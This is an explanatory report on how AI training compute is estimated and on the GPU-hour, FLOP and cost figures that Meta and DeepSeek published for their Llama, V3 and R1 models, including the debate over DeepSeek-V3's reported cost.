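# How Meta and DeepSeek disclose the computing power used to train their open-weight models

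## How training compute is counted

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It has become the usual measure of the size of a training effort, largely because it predicts results fairly well. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that a language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as compute grows, provided the model and its training data grow too. The European Union's AI Act also classifies models partly by a compute threshold. Developers and outsiders usually calculate training compute from other quantities, and developers differ in which of those they publish.

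Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, both develop open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, whether or not the data and code are public. A closed model's parameters are private, and it runs only on the service of its developer or a partner. Meta became known for open-weight models through its Llama family. It began a second family in April 2026 with *Introducing Muse Spark*, and in October it released weights from that family under a licence with limited commercial terms, in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, judged Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model by a wide margin, though still behind the best Chinese ones. DeepSeek is best known for its V3 and R1 models. Its V4.1-Flash, from September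 2026, carries the permissive MIT licence, which allows commercial use, according to Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*.

### What a developer can publish

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. The parameter count determines how much memory the model takes up, but training compute also depends on the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The European Commission (2025) works through several small models in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. One with 600 million parameters took more compute than one with 3.8 billion because its developer trained it on eleven times as many tokens.

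A token is not a fixed amount of text. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on that family, reports that an average token held 3.94 characters of English in Llama 3 and 3.17 in Llama 2, so the same English text takes about a fifth fewer tokens in Llama 3. A token count may also include repeated text. The developer of one model in the Commission's annex trained it on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion training tokens.

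A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication; FLOP/s is the rate per second. A total in FLOP does not depend on which machines did the work, so it is the natural figure for comparing the training of two models. It does not show how long the training took or what it cost, and it ignores the precision of the numbers involved. Chips perform low-precision arithmetic faster, but the Commission counts all operations equally, and so does *Estimation*, which documents the research group Epoch AI's database of AI models.

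A GPU-hour is one graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI training, in use for one hour. GPU-hours are closer than FLOP to what a developer pays for, but the number of FLOP a GPU can perform in an hour depends on the chip. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) lists a peak of 312 teraFLOP/s (trillion FLOP per second) for Nvidia's A100 and 989 for the later H100. Estimating the total FLOP used in training therefore requires both the chip type and the number of GPU-hours.

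Energy is the relevant measure for electricity use or emissions, but the total depends heavily on which equipment is counted. A developer can count only the chips by multiplying GPU-hours by the chip's power rating. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.82 to include the rest of the server and, for 2025, by 1.08 for cooling and other overheads, which together nearly double the result. Estimating FLOP from energy is unreliable because, as *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) points out, a chip held up by data transfers can register as busy while it does little useful arithmetic.

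Dollar cost is the easiest measure of training compute to understand, but the least directly tied to the number of calculations performed. The figure may be what the developer actually paid, or it may be GPU-hours multiplied by a rental price the developer assumed, and the two can differ substantially.

### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

In a dense model, every token passes through essentially all of the parameters. Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model with 405 billion parameters. Meta's researchers chose this design to keep training stable. A mixture-of-experts model instead divides large parts of its layers into many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it has 671 billion parameters in total and uses 37 billion of them, called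 active parameters, for each token.

A model's total parameter count determines how much memory it needs, but the amount of arithmetic per token depends on the active parameters. Using DeepSeek-V3's total in a compute estimate would therefore make the estimate about eighteen times too high. The Commission's formula uses total parameters, but it is offered only for dense models.

A model can also have more than one active parameter count. DeepSeek (2026) describes V4.1-Flash as having 552 billion parameters, with 8 billion active for input and 16 billion for output. A reader who doesn't know how training divides between the two can estimate its training compute only to within a factor of two.

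### From parameters and tokens to FLOP

The standard estimate is short:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of FLOP per parameter for each training token, with 2 in the forward pass and 4 in the backward pass. In the forward pass, the model turns its input into a prediction. Nearly all of the work is matrix multiplication, in which each parameter multiplies an incoming number and the result is added to a running sum. That is one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass works out how to change the parameters to reduce the error, and it needs two matrix multiplications of the same size. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of Earth observation data, counts 2 FLOP for carrying the error signal back to the previous layer and 2 FLOP for computing the correction to the parameters.

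Kaplan and colleagues used the estimate in 2020. Later that year, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, used it too. The paper already counted only active parameters, halving the parameter count for Google's T5 because each token passes through only half of that model.

The largest omission from the estimate is usually attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the others in its context. The computation this takes grows with the length of the context. Kaplan and colleagues counted the forward pass as 2 × parameters plus 2 × layers × context length × model width operations per token, then dropped the second term because it was small for their models. With the dimensions of Llama 3.1 405B (126 layers, a width of 16,384), that term adds about 4% at a context of 8,192 tokens and about 67% at 131,072. Meta used the longer context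 only in a later stage of pre-training, so the effect on the whole run is much closer to 4%.

Other counts suggest how large the short formula's error usually is. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) counted the compute for three Llama 2 models more fully and got totals 12 to 20% higher than the formula gives. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American company Reflection AI, says attention makes up about 2% of the total for Beam, where each document in a training sequence attends only to itself. All of these figures are within the 30% margin of error that the Commission accepts from companies, so the formula is accurate enough for ordinary pre-training.

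To save memory, a developer can discard intermediate results from the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. Counting this recomputation would raise the multiplier from 6 to about 8 if the whole forward pass were redone. The convention is to leave it out, on the view that it adds nothing to the training, and the Commission says developers need not count it.

The formula also fits reinforcement learning badly. In this kind of post-training, the model generates answers, receives scores for them, and learns from the scores. Generating the answers takes only forward passes. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 10 FLOP per parameter per generated token: 2 for the forward pass that generates the token, 2 for another that checks it against a reference copy of the model, and 6 for the usual training cost.

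### From FLOP to GPU-hours and dollars

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak FLOP/s that training achieves. It is always well short of 100%, since chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. With it, a FLOP total converts into chip time, and chip time into money:

GPU-hours = training FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600)

cost = GPU-hours × assumed hourly price

A hypothetical mixture-of-experts model with 200 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active, would need 6 × 20 billion × 12 trillion, or 1.44 × 10^24 FLOP, to train on 12 trillion tokens. If each chip has a peak of 1,000 teraFLOP/s, roughly that of an H100, and runs at 40% utilisation, it performs 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour (3,600 seconds). The run would therefore take one million GPU-hours, or about three weeks on 2,000 chips. At $2 per GPU-hour, it would cost $2 million.

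Now keep the model and its training data fixed and change the rest:

| Case | Peak (teraFLOP/s) | Utilisation | Price per GPU-hour | Training FLOP | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 40% | $2 | 1.44 × 10^24 | 1.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Half the utilisation | 1,000 | 20% | $2 | 1.44 × 10^24 | 2.0 million | $4.0 million |
| Older chip (A100) | 312 | 40% | $2 | 1.44 × 10^24 | 3.2 million | $6.4 million |
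| Newer chip, poorly used | 2,250 | 18% | $2 | 1.44 × 10^24 | 1.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Higher price | 1,000 | 40% | $3 | 1.44 × 10^24 | 1.0 million | $3.0 million |

The table uses the same price of $2 an hour for all three chips to keep the comparison simple. In practice, an older chip normally rents for less and a newer one for more, so a training run that takes more hours does not necessarily cost more.

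The fourth row uses Beam's peak and utilisation. Reflection's engineers reached 21% utilisation in steady running, but the average was 18% because the system took a while to get back up to speed after each restart. Meta reported 38 to 43% for Llama 3.1 405B on H100s, and Epoch AI treats 30 to 50% as typical of large runs. High utilisation is harder to reach on Reflection's chips, which have more than twice the peak of H100s, and with a mixture-of-experts model, which has to send tokens between the chips that hold different experts. The gap therefore does not show that Reflection's engineering was worse. The communication between chips also means that a mixture-of-experts design tends to save less in GPU-hours than in FLOP.

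Hourly prices are just as uncertain. Denain and Wu (2026) did this conversion for several companies' models in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, using $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour and 15 to 35% utilisation for pre-training. They chose the low utilisation because they assumed H800 chips, which match the H100's peak computing speed but have slower memory and connections. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s.

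GPU-hours can also be converted to FLOP, but the result again depends on the assumed chip and utilization. If a developer publishes only a total of one million GPU-hours, the training compute could be about 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP (A100s at 30% utilization) or 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP (H100s at 50%), a fivefold difference.

GPU-hours are also ambiguous, because a developer could fairly publish either the time spent on training steps that count, which is all the formula covers, or the total time the run held the chips. Beam's pre-training comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the short estimate, which should take about 2.3 million GPU-hours at 18% utilisation. The run held 6,144 chips for 21.9 days, or 3.2 million GPU-hours. Most of the difference comes from crashes, restarts, repeated work and 1.7 days in which Reflection used the cluster for other things.

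### The final run and the work before it

These calculations cover the final training run, which produced the released model. It includes pre-training, the long first stage of learning from a very large body of text, and post-training, the later stages that shape the model's behaviour and reasoning. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives the final run's compute as the common meaning of a model's compute. Development compute is a much broader measure that covers all computing used in research towards the model, including the final run, experiments, synthetic data (training text that models generate), failed runs and models the developer never releases.

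Suppose the developer of the invented model had first trained 200 small test versions, each with 1% of the final run's compute, and had also abandoned one full-size attempt halfway. The tests add 2.88 × 10^24 FLOP and the abandoned run adds 0.72 × 10^24. Development compute is then 5.04 × 10^24 FLOP, three and a half times the final run, though 1.44 × 10^24 is still the correct figure for the final run alone. The ratio would probably be higher in dollars because, as Denain and Wu note, experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than a final run.

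For the most capable models, the European Commission wants developers to count the computing used to generate private synthetic data, including samples they discard. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. The Commission lets developers leave out exploratory research, failed experiments whose results they discard, and the training of any "parent" model whose abilities they pass on to a new one. So a developer that uses a large model to generate private training text for a smaller one must count the computing used to generate the text, but not the computing used to train the large model.

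## What Meta and DeepSeek reported

Meta and DeepSeek have both published GPU-hours for several of their models. Meta first published them as part of an estimate of carbon emissions. DeepSeek listed a dollar cost alongside its GPU-hours to support its argument that V3 was cheap to train. Llama 3.1 405B is the only model covered here whose developer published a total in FLOP.

### Llama 2 and the carbon estimate

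Meta's carbon estimates go back to its first Llama model. In *LLaMA*, published in February 2023, Meta's researchers multiplied GPU-hours by the power of each GPU and by a factor for the data centre's overheads, then converted the energy into carbon dioxide at the US average of 0.385 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. They estimated that the whole project used 2,048 A100 GPUs for about five months, consumed 2,638 megawatt-hours of electricity and produced 1,015 tonnes of emissions. If those GPUs ran without a break, that is about 7.4 million GPU-hours. This is a rough estimate of development compute, and Meta's totals for later models all cover less.

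Llama 2 followed in July 2023. Its paper, *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), lists the GPU-hours used to pre-train four sizes of the model, named by parameter count in billions: 184,320 for 7B, 368,640 for 13B, 1,038,336 for 34B and 1,720,320 for 70B. The total of 3,311,616 GPU-hours, all on A100s, excludes the fine-tuning that turned the base models into the Llama 2-Chat assistants.

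Meta's total includes the hours spent training the 34B version, whose release the company delayed because the team had not had time to test it thoroughly for harmful behaviour. That version accounts for 31% of the hours, so anyone who wants the figure for only the released models has to subtract it.

The individual figures look more like allocated machine time than measured use. The 13B figure is exactly twice the 7B figure, and the 70B figure equals 2,048 chips for exactly 35 days. Actual use was probably close to these figures, but they are less precise than their six or seven digits make them look.

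The hours appear in a table whose purpose was to estimate emissions, which came to 539 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Touvron and colleagues multiplied the hours by each chip's maximum rated power, which was 350 watts for the 34B model and 400 for the others, because Meta's two clusters had different power caps. They listed what this leaves out:

- the network that connects the chips
- the parts of each server other than its GPUs
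- cooling
- the manufacture of the hardware

They also warned that a chip's real power draw depends on how hard it is working.

The paper is inconsistent about cooling. The text excludes it, but the table's caption describes the power figures as adjusted for "power usage efficiency", which normally means an allowance for cooling and other overheads. Dividing the emissions by the energy gives about 0.423 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, 10% above the rate in the first Llama paper. An overhead allowance of that size would explain the difference exactly. The inconsistency affects the carbon estimate but not the GPU-hours.

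Meta did not report a FLOP total with these hours. The closest it came was a year later, when *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reported that Llama 3.1 405B used almost 50 times the compute of the largest Llama 2. That puts Llama 2 70B at roughly 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The earlier paper gives 2 trillion training tokens for Llama 2, but the later one gives 1.8 trillion.

### Llama 3.1

Meta published more about Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024, than about any of its other models. Pre-training took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP on 15.6 trillion tokens. Meta's researchers chose the size of the model using this FLOP figure as a budget. They trained small models, with 40 million to 16 billion parameters and budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP, and looked for the best balance between parameters and tokens at each budget. Extending the trend to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP suggested 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion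 tokens. The results showed that small departures from the best balance had little effect on performance, so the researchers settled on 405 billion parameters.

Those experiments are development compute. Meta gave the range of their compute budgets but not the total. The largest budget was less than a three-thousandth of the final run's.

Meta used up to 16,384 H100s for the final run, out of a cluster of about 24,000. Utilisation varied by stage. On 8,192 chips, each chip sustained 430 teraFLOP/s, or 43% of its peak. On 16,384 chips, utilisation fell to 41% because Meta kept the number of tokens in each training step constant, which left each group of chips with less work at a time. It fell again, to 38%, when Meta lengthened the context from about 8,000 tokens to about 128,000. This long-context stage used about 800 billion tokens.

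A run of this size also stops often, because the chips work in sync and one failure can force the whole job to restart. Over 54 days, Meta counted 466 interruptions, or about one every three hours. It had planned 47 of them, mostly for maintenance. Confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused 78% of the 419 unplanned interruptions. Meta attributed 58.7% of the 419 to GPUs, but its own counts add up to 268, or 64%. The discrepancy comes from one table row, for faulty GPUs, which lists 148 failures as 30.1% of the total instead of 35.3%.

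Despite this, more than 90% of the run's elapsed time went to useful training. Software handled nearly all of the restarts, and staff had to do significant manual work only three times.

Meta put the GPU-hours in the model card, a short document that a developer publishes with a model. Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalogue page that reproduces the card's figures, lists 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours for the 405B model, 7.0 million for the 70B and 1.46 million for the 8B. The total, 39.3 million, also appears in NVIDIA's catalogue. The 405B model's GPU-hours would take about 78 days on 16,384 chips, so the 54 days of interruption records cover at most about two thirds of the run.

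The card describes the hours as "training" without separating pre-training from post-training, so the total may include some fine-tuning. It also defines them as the GPU time required to train each model, which could include or exclude time lost to interruptions. Because more than 90% of the time was spent on useful work, interruptions affect the total by a tenth at most.

As with Llama 2, Meta reports an emissions estimate alongside the hours. The total for all three sizes is 11,390 tonnes based on the carbon intensity of the local electricity supply, and zero after counting Meta's purchases of renewable energy. The method behind the estimate is harder to trace than before. In *What is the methodology used to measure the carbon footprint of training*, posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, mrchrisadams pointed out that the model card links to a paper that appears to be about Google's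 data centres. Another user replied that the Llama 2 paper explains the method.

### Llama 4

In April 2025, Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and again gave GPU-hours in the model card. Llama 4 was Meta's first mixture-of-experts family. According to Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, another catalogue copy of a model card, Scout took 5.0 million H100 GPU-hours and Maverick 2.38 million. The combined 7.38 million explicitly covers only pre-training.

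Scout took about twice as many GPU-hours to train as Maverick, although it has far fewer total parameters (109 billion compared with 400 billion). Both models use 17 billion parameters for each token, so the main difference is the amount of training data, which was about 40 trillion tokens for Scout and 22 trillion for Maverick. Scout also took more GPU-hours per trillion tokens, at 125,000 compared with 108,000 for Maverick. Meta does not explain this difference in the model card.

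The 7.38 million hours are less than a fifth of the total for Llama 3.1, but they do not include Behemoth, the much larger model that Meta used as a teacher for the smaller ones. According to Meta's announcement of the family, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Behemoth has 288 billion active parameters and nearly 2 trillion in total. Meta pre-trained it on 32,000 GPUs using 8-bit arithmetic, and each GPU sustained 390 teraFLOP/s.

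Meta did not give GPU-hours or a FLOP total for Behemoth, which was still in training at the time. It also did not give the length of the run, which would have been enough to calculate both. The announcement puts the overall data mixture at more than 30 trillion tokens but does not say how much of it Meta used to train Behemoth. Maverick was trained partly on Behemoth's predictions, so its 2.38 million GPU-hours leave out some of the computing used to produce it.

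Meta disclosed less about Scout and Maverick than it had about Llama 3.1 405B. The *Meta Transparency Report*, from the Stanford research centre CRFM, scores the company on a list of disclosures. It gives Meta no credit for the compute of the final training run, because Meta did not state it in FLOP. Meta also gets no credit for hardware, because it left out the number of chips, or for the duration of training, because it gave GPU-hours but no calendar time.

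The score for compute is strict, because Meta published the active parameters and training tokens for Scout and Maverick, which are enough for the standard estimate. But the Llama 3 paper also gives Meta's own FLOP total, the chips' measured speed and the GPU-hours, which readers could compare with one another. Of those three figures, only the GPU-hours are available for Scout and Maverick.

### DeepSeek-V3

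DeepSeek set out the cost of V3 in the introduction to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* in December 2024. The table has three stages:

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Context extension is further training on longer texts, which DeepSeek did in two steps, first to 32,000 tokens and then to 128,000. Post-training, which consisted of fine-tuning on example answers and then reinforcement learning, took less than 0.2% of the GPU-hours. This was partly because V3 learned its reasoning from an R1-series model, whose own training is not in the table.

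Two other figures in the report allow a check on the largest line. DeepSeek says each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours, and it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens:

180,000 × 14.8 = 2,664,000 GPU-hours

The cluster had 2,048 H800s, so training on a trillion tokens would take 180,000 GPU hours ÷ 2,048 GPUs, or about 88 hours. That matches the 3.7 days in the report. All of pre-training would take about 54 days, which fits DeepSeek's statement that it finished in under two months.

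This shows that the figures are consistent with each other, but they may not be independent. The product matches the table's figure exactly, which suggests that DeepSeek multiplied a rounded rate by the token count instead of adding up logged machine time. If so, the total may leave out hours when the cluster was restarting or idle. But DeepSeek says that training was very stable and that it never had to return to an earlier version of the model and repeat work, so any missing time may have been small.

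DeepSeek calculated the dollar column by multiplying GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, so the $5.576 million total is not a record of what it spent. Each extra dollar in the assumed price would add $2.788 million to the total.

Directly after giving the $5.576 million figure, DeepSeek wrote that the costs "include only the official training of DeepSeek-V3" and exclude those "associated with prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a design to see how much it contributes.) In the terms used earlier, the figure covers the final training run but not development compute, a distinction central to the later dispute over it. The report's abstract, however, gives 2.788 million GPU-hours for V3's "full training" without mentioning the exclusions.

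### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, in January 2025. The cost came out that September, when the journal *Nature* published a version of the paper. The breakdown is in the supplementary material of the revised *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), again at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour:

| Stage | Chips and time | H800 GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 512 for about 198 hours | 101,000 | $202,000 |
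| Creating fine-tuning data | | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 512 for about 80 hours | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | | 147,000 | $294,000 |

R1-Zero, which accounts for more than two thirds of the total, is a separate model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone. In each of 10,400 training steps, the model produced 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers in all. An answer could be up to 32,768 tokens long at first, and up to 65,536 after step 8,200.

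To train R1 itself, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used the 5,000 GPU-hours in the middle row of the table to create the fine-tuning data.

Multiplying the chip counts by the training times gives the hours in the table: 512 × 198 is about 101,000, and 512 × 80 is about 41,000. The text also gives R1's training time as about four days, which is slightly longer than the 80 hours (three and a third days) used in the table.

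The $294,000 is in addition to the cost of V3's base model, from which both R1-Zero and R1 were trained. Pre-training and context extension for that model had a calculated cost of $5.566 million. The reasoning training added only about 5%, bringing the total cost of building R1 from scratch to $5.86 million, about twenty times the $294,000 figure.

The total also leaves out some of the work on R1. DeepSeek said it used A100s to prepare for the experiments with a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model, and that the results gave it the confidence to move to the full-size one. It did not say how many A100s it used or for how long, and the table covers only H800s. The table also has no line for the six smaller models that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on the same 800,000 examples.

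### The published figures together

The table below gives the figures the developers published, with blanks where they published none. The GPU-hours cover different work. For Llama 2 and Llama 4 they cover pre-training only, while for DeepSeek-V3 they include post-training. The R1 row covers R1-Zero, data creation and R1, but not the base model. An A100 also does much less arithmetic per hour than an H100 or H800.

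| Model | Date | Chip | Training tokens | GPU-hours | FLOP | Dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | July 2023 | A100 | 2 trillion | 184,320 | | |
| Llama 2 13B | July 2023 | A100 | 2 trillion | 368,640 | | |
| Llama 2 34B (not released) | July 2023 | A100 | 2 trillion | 1,038,336 | | |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | A100 | 2 trillion | 1,720,320 | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | H100 | about 15 trillion | 1.46 million | | |
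| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | H100 | about 15 trillion | 7.0 million | | |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | H100 | 15.6 trillion | 30.84 million | 3.8 × 10^25 | |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | H800 | 14.8 trillion | 2.788 million | | $5.576 million |
| DeepSeek-R1 (added to V3) | January 2025 | H800 | | 147,000 | | $294,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | H100 | about 40 trillion | 5.0 million | | |
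| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | H100 | about 22 trillion | 2.38 million | | |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (preview only) | April 2025 | | | | | |

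## Whether the figures hold up and what they leave out

In January 2025, about a month after DeepSeek published V3's cost table, many people took the $5.576 million total to be the cost of building DeepSeek's models. Investors worried that cheap models would threaten the leading American companies and sold technology shares, according to a Reuters report carried by CTV News. Nvidia's shares fell sharply. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, soon called the figure wrong in *DeepSeek Debates* and compared it to presenting one part of a product's bill of materials as the cost of the whole product.

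DeepSeek's figure of 2.788 million GPU-hours for V3's final run could be accurate even if that run was a small part of the company's total spending. SemiAnalysis's own writers did not dispute the cost of the run itself. Seven months later, Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, put a single DeepSeek training run at $5 million, while stressing that this excludes experiments and researchers' pay.

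### Comparing V3 with Llama 3.1 405B

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek trained V3 on similar amounts of text, using chips with the same peak computing speed. If both companies reported accurately, the ratio of the models' GPU-hours should roughly match the ratio of their FLOP. The table shows the results of applying the standard formula to the published figures. Neither company published this comparison.

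| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 405 billion | 37 billion | 10.9 |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion | 1.05 |
| Training FLOP | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 11.5 |
| GPU-hours | 30.84 million | 2.664 million (pre-training) | 11.6 |
| TeraFLOP/s per chip | 341 | 343 | 1.0 |
| Share of 16-bit peak | about 35% | about 35% | 1.0 |

The two ratios are almost identical. V3 took far fewer GPU-hours because each token passed through about an eleventh as many parameters. DeepSeek did not claim that its chips each did more arithmetic than Meta's.

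V3 did have one advantage in speed, because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, for which the chips' peak speed is about twice as high. V3's training used only about 17% of that peak. DeepSeek probably lost much of the benefit to communication between chips. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a later company paper, says that communication tied up as many as 20 of the 132 processor cores on each H800 chip during training.

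The check assumes that DeepSeek reported its token count accurately. Anyone can count V3's parameters in the downloaded weights, but they can't tell from the weights how much text the model was trained on. If DeepSeek had used twice as many tokens and twice as many GPU-hours as it reported, the ratios would be the same.

### Timing V3's training

Because V3's design is public, other companies can copy it and measure how fast the model trains without finishing the training. ezyang notes in *DeepSeek-V3* that MLPerf, an industry benchmark suite, has adopted V3 as a test of large-scale pre-training. NVIDIA's *Performance*, a page of results for its own training software, includes runs of V3 on 1,024 H100s. The table converts the measured speeds into the GPU-hours needed to train on 14.8 trillion tokens.

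| Source | Tokens per second per chip | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's report, H800s | 1,543 (implied) | 2.66 million | $5.3 million |
| Nvidia software 25.09, H100s | 1,297 | 3.17 million | $6.3 million |
| Nvidia software 25.07, H100s | 887 | 4.63 million | $9.3 million |

Nvidia's faster result is still 16% slower than DeepSeek's implied speed, even though Nvidia had two advantages. Its H100 chips exchange data with others in the same server at up to 900 gigabytes per second, compared with 400 for DeepSeek's H800s, and its benchmark forces tokens to be spread evenly across the experts.

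However, training speed depends heavily on software. Nvidia's newer result was 46% faster than its earlier one on the same number of the same chips. DeepSeek's engineers wrote custom software for V3 that overlaps computation with communication. They also avoided splitting layers across chips, whereas Nvidia split them in both runs. DeepSeek's figure is therefore plausible, though it would mean its engineers did better than Nvidia's on slower hardware. If V3's actual training speed was closer to Nvidia's faster result, pre-training cost about $1 million more than DeepSeek reported.

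The Llama figure looks conservative by comparison. Patel and Nishball reported about 54% utilisation in a benchmark of the same 405B design on 2,304 H100s, compared with the 41% Meta reported for most of pre-training. They put the cost of training on 15 trillion tokens at $29.1 million. At the $1.42 per GPU-hour they use elsewhere in the article, that is about 20 million GPU-hours, a third less than Meta's total. Benchmarks are short and avoid most of the interruptions that slowed Meta down, and Nvidia had improved its software since Meta's run.

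DeepSeek's assumed price also looks reasonable. The $1.42 is the estimated cost of owning and running an H100, without a rental company's profit. Denain and Wu assumed a range of $1.50 to $3.00, which would put V3's total between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

In a letter to the US commerce secretary, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) cited internal Nvidia records that put V3's training at 2.788 million GPU-hours. The quoted sentence matches the abstract of the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* word for word, so Nvidia's staff were probably repeating DeepSeek's figure rather than confirming it independently.

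### DeepSeek's stock of chips

Much of the doubt about V3's cost came from estimates of how many chips DeepSeek had. Patel and colleagues believed the company had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H800, and shared them with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded DeepSeek. They estimated $1.6 billion for servers (an earlier version said $1.3 billion) and $944 million to operate them.

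Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, said in a television interview that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. The German technology outlet heise suggested in *DeepSeek* that Wang had mistaken a total for all Hopper chips for a count of H100s. It broke the SemiAnalysis estimate down into 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, plus 10,000 older A100s. An H20 has much less computing power than an H100, so the chip count overstates how much training they could do.

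Even if the estimate is right, it does not contradict the $5.576 million figure for V3, which is the rental value of 2,048 chips for about 57 days. A company uses the servers it buys for years. Running 50,000 chips for one year would provide 438 million GPU-hours, of which V3 used the equivalent of about 0.6%. Buying only the 2,048 chips would also cost far more than renting them for two months. Patel and Nishball put the upfront cost of an eight-chip H100 server, with its share of networking and storage, at about $250,000 for a large cloud company. At that price the cluster would cost $64 million, but DeepSeek could use it for other work as soon as V3 was finished.

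The accuracy of the SemiAnalysis estimate is hard to judge. Patel and colleagues worded the chip counts as beliefs, named no source, and referred readers to a paid product for details. They also mentioned outstanding orders for H20s, so some of the 50,000 chips may not have arrived. The server cost depends on the chip count, so it is not independent evidence for that count.

In June 2025, US officials told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s obtained after the United States banned their export to China. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. DeepSeek later acknowledged owning A100s too, but said it had used them for preparatory work on R1.

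Examining V3 cannot establish which chips DeepSeek used to train it. In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reported that traces of V3's initial values remain in its published weights and match Hopper hardware, but the method cannot distinguish an H800 from an H100. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* describes several design choices that suit the H800's slower connections, such as sending each token to experts on at most four servers. These choices are weak evidence that DeepSeek used H800s.

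The answer matters for export controls, but much less for the training figures, because the two chips have the same peak speed.

### Experiments before the final run

DeepSeek later described some of the experiments that the $5.576 million leaves out. Its engineers tested new techniques on small models, did a little tuning at large scale, and then combined everything in one full run. They tried 8-bit training on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters before using it for V3.

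Gregory Allen, of the think tank CSIS, told a congressional committee that hundreds of experiments had preceded the final run. In Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, Lambert guessed that pre-training experiments took two to four times the compute of the reported run, which would be about 6 to 11 million GPU-hours. He based this on how laboratories usually work, without data from DeepSeek. Lambert works at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, where his team had fine-tuned about 1,000 models to arrive at one post-training recipe. His estimate left out other projects that contributed to V3, including the reasoning model that produced some of its training data.

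Lambert called it deceptive to price a model by the rental cost of its final run. He later added a note saying that DeepSeek had stated what its figure excluded, and that his complaint was mostly about the public reaction.

The Allen Institute has measured the computing and electricity used to develop its own models, as well as the electricity used in the final training runs. For *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) recorded one server's power use many times a second during each run and scaled the result up to the whole cluster. Development took 813 runs, which used 680,000 of the project's 1.65 million GPU-hours and 459 megawatt-hours of electricity. The final runs used 913 megawatt-hours, or 67% of the combined energy. They gave no error range, but described the energy figures as a lower bound because they measured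 only the GPUs.

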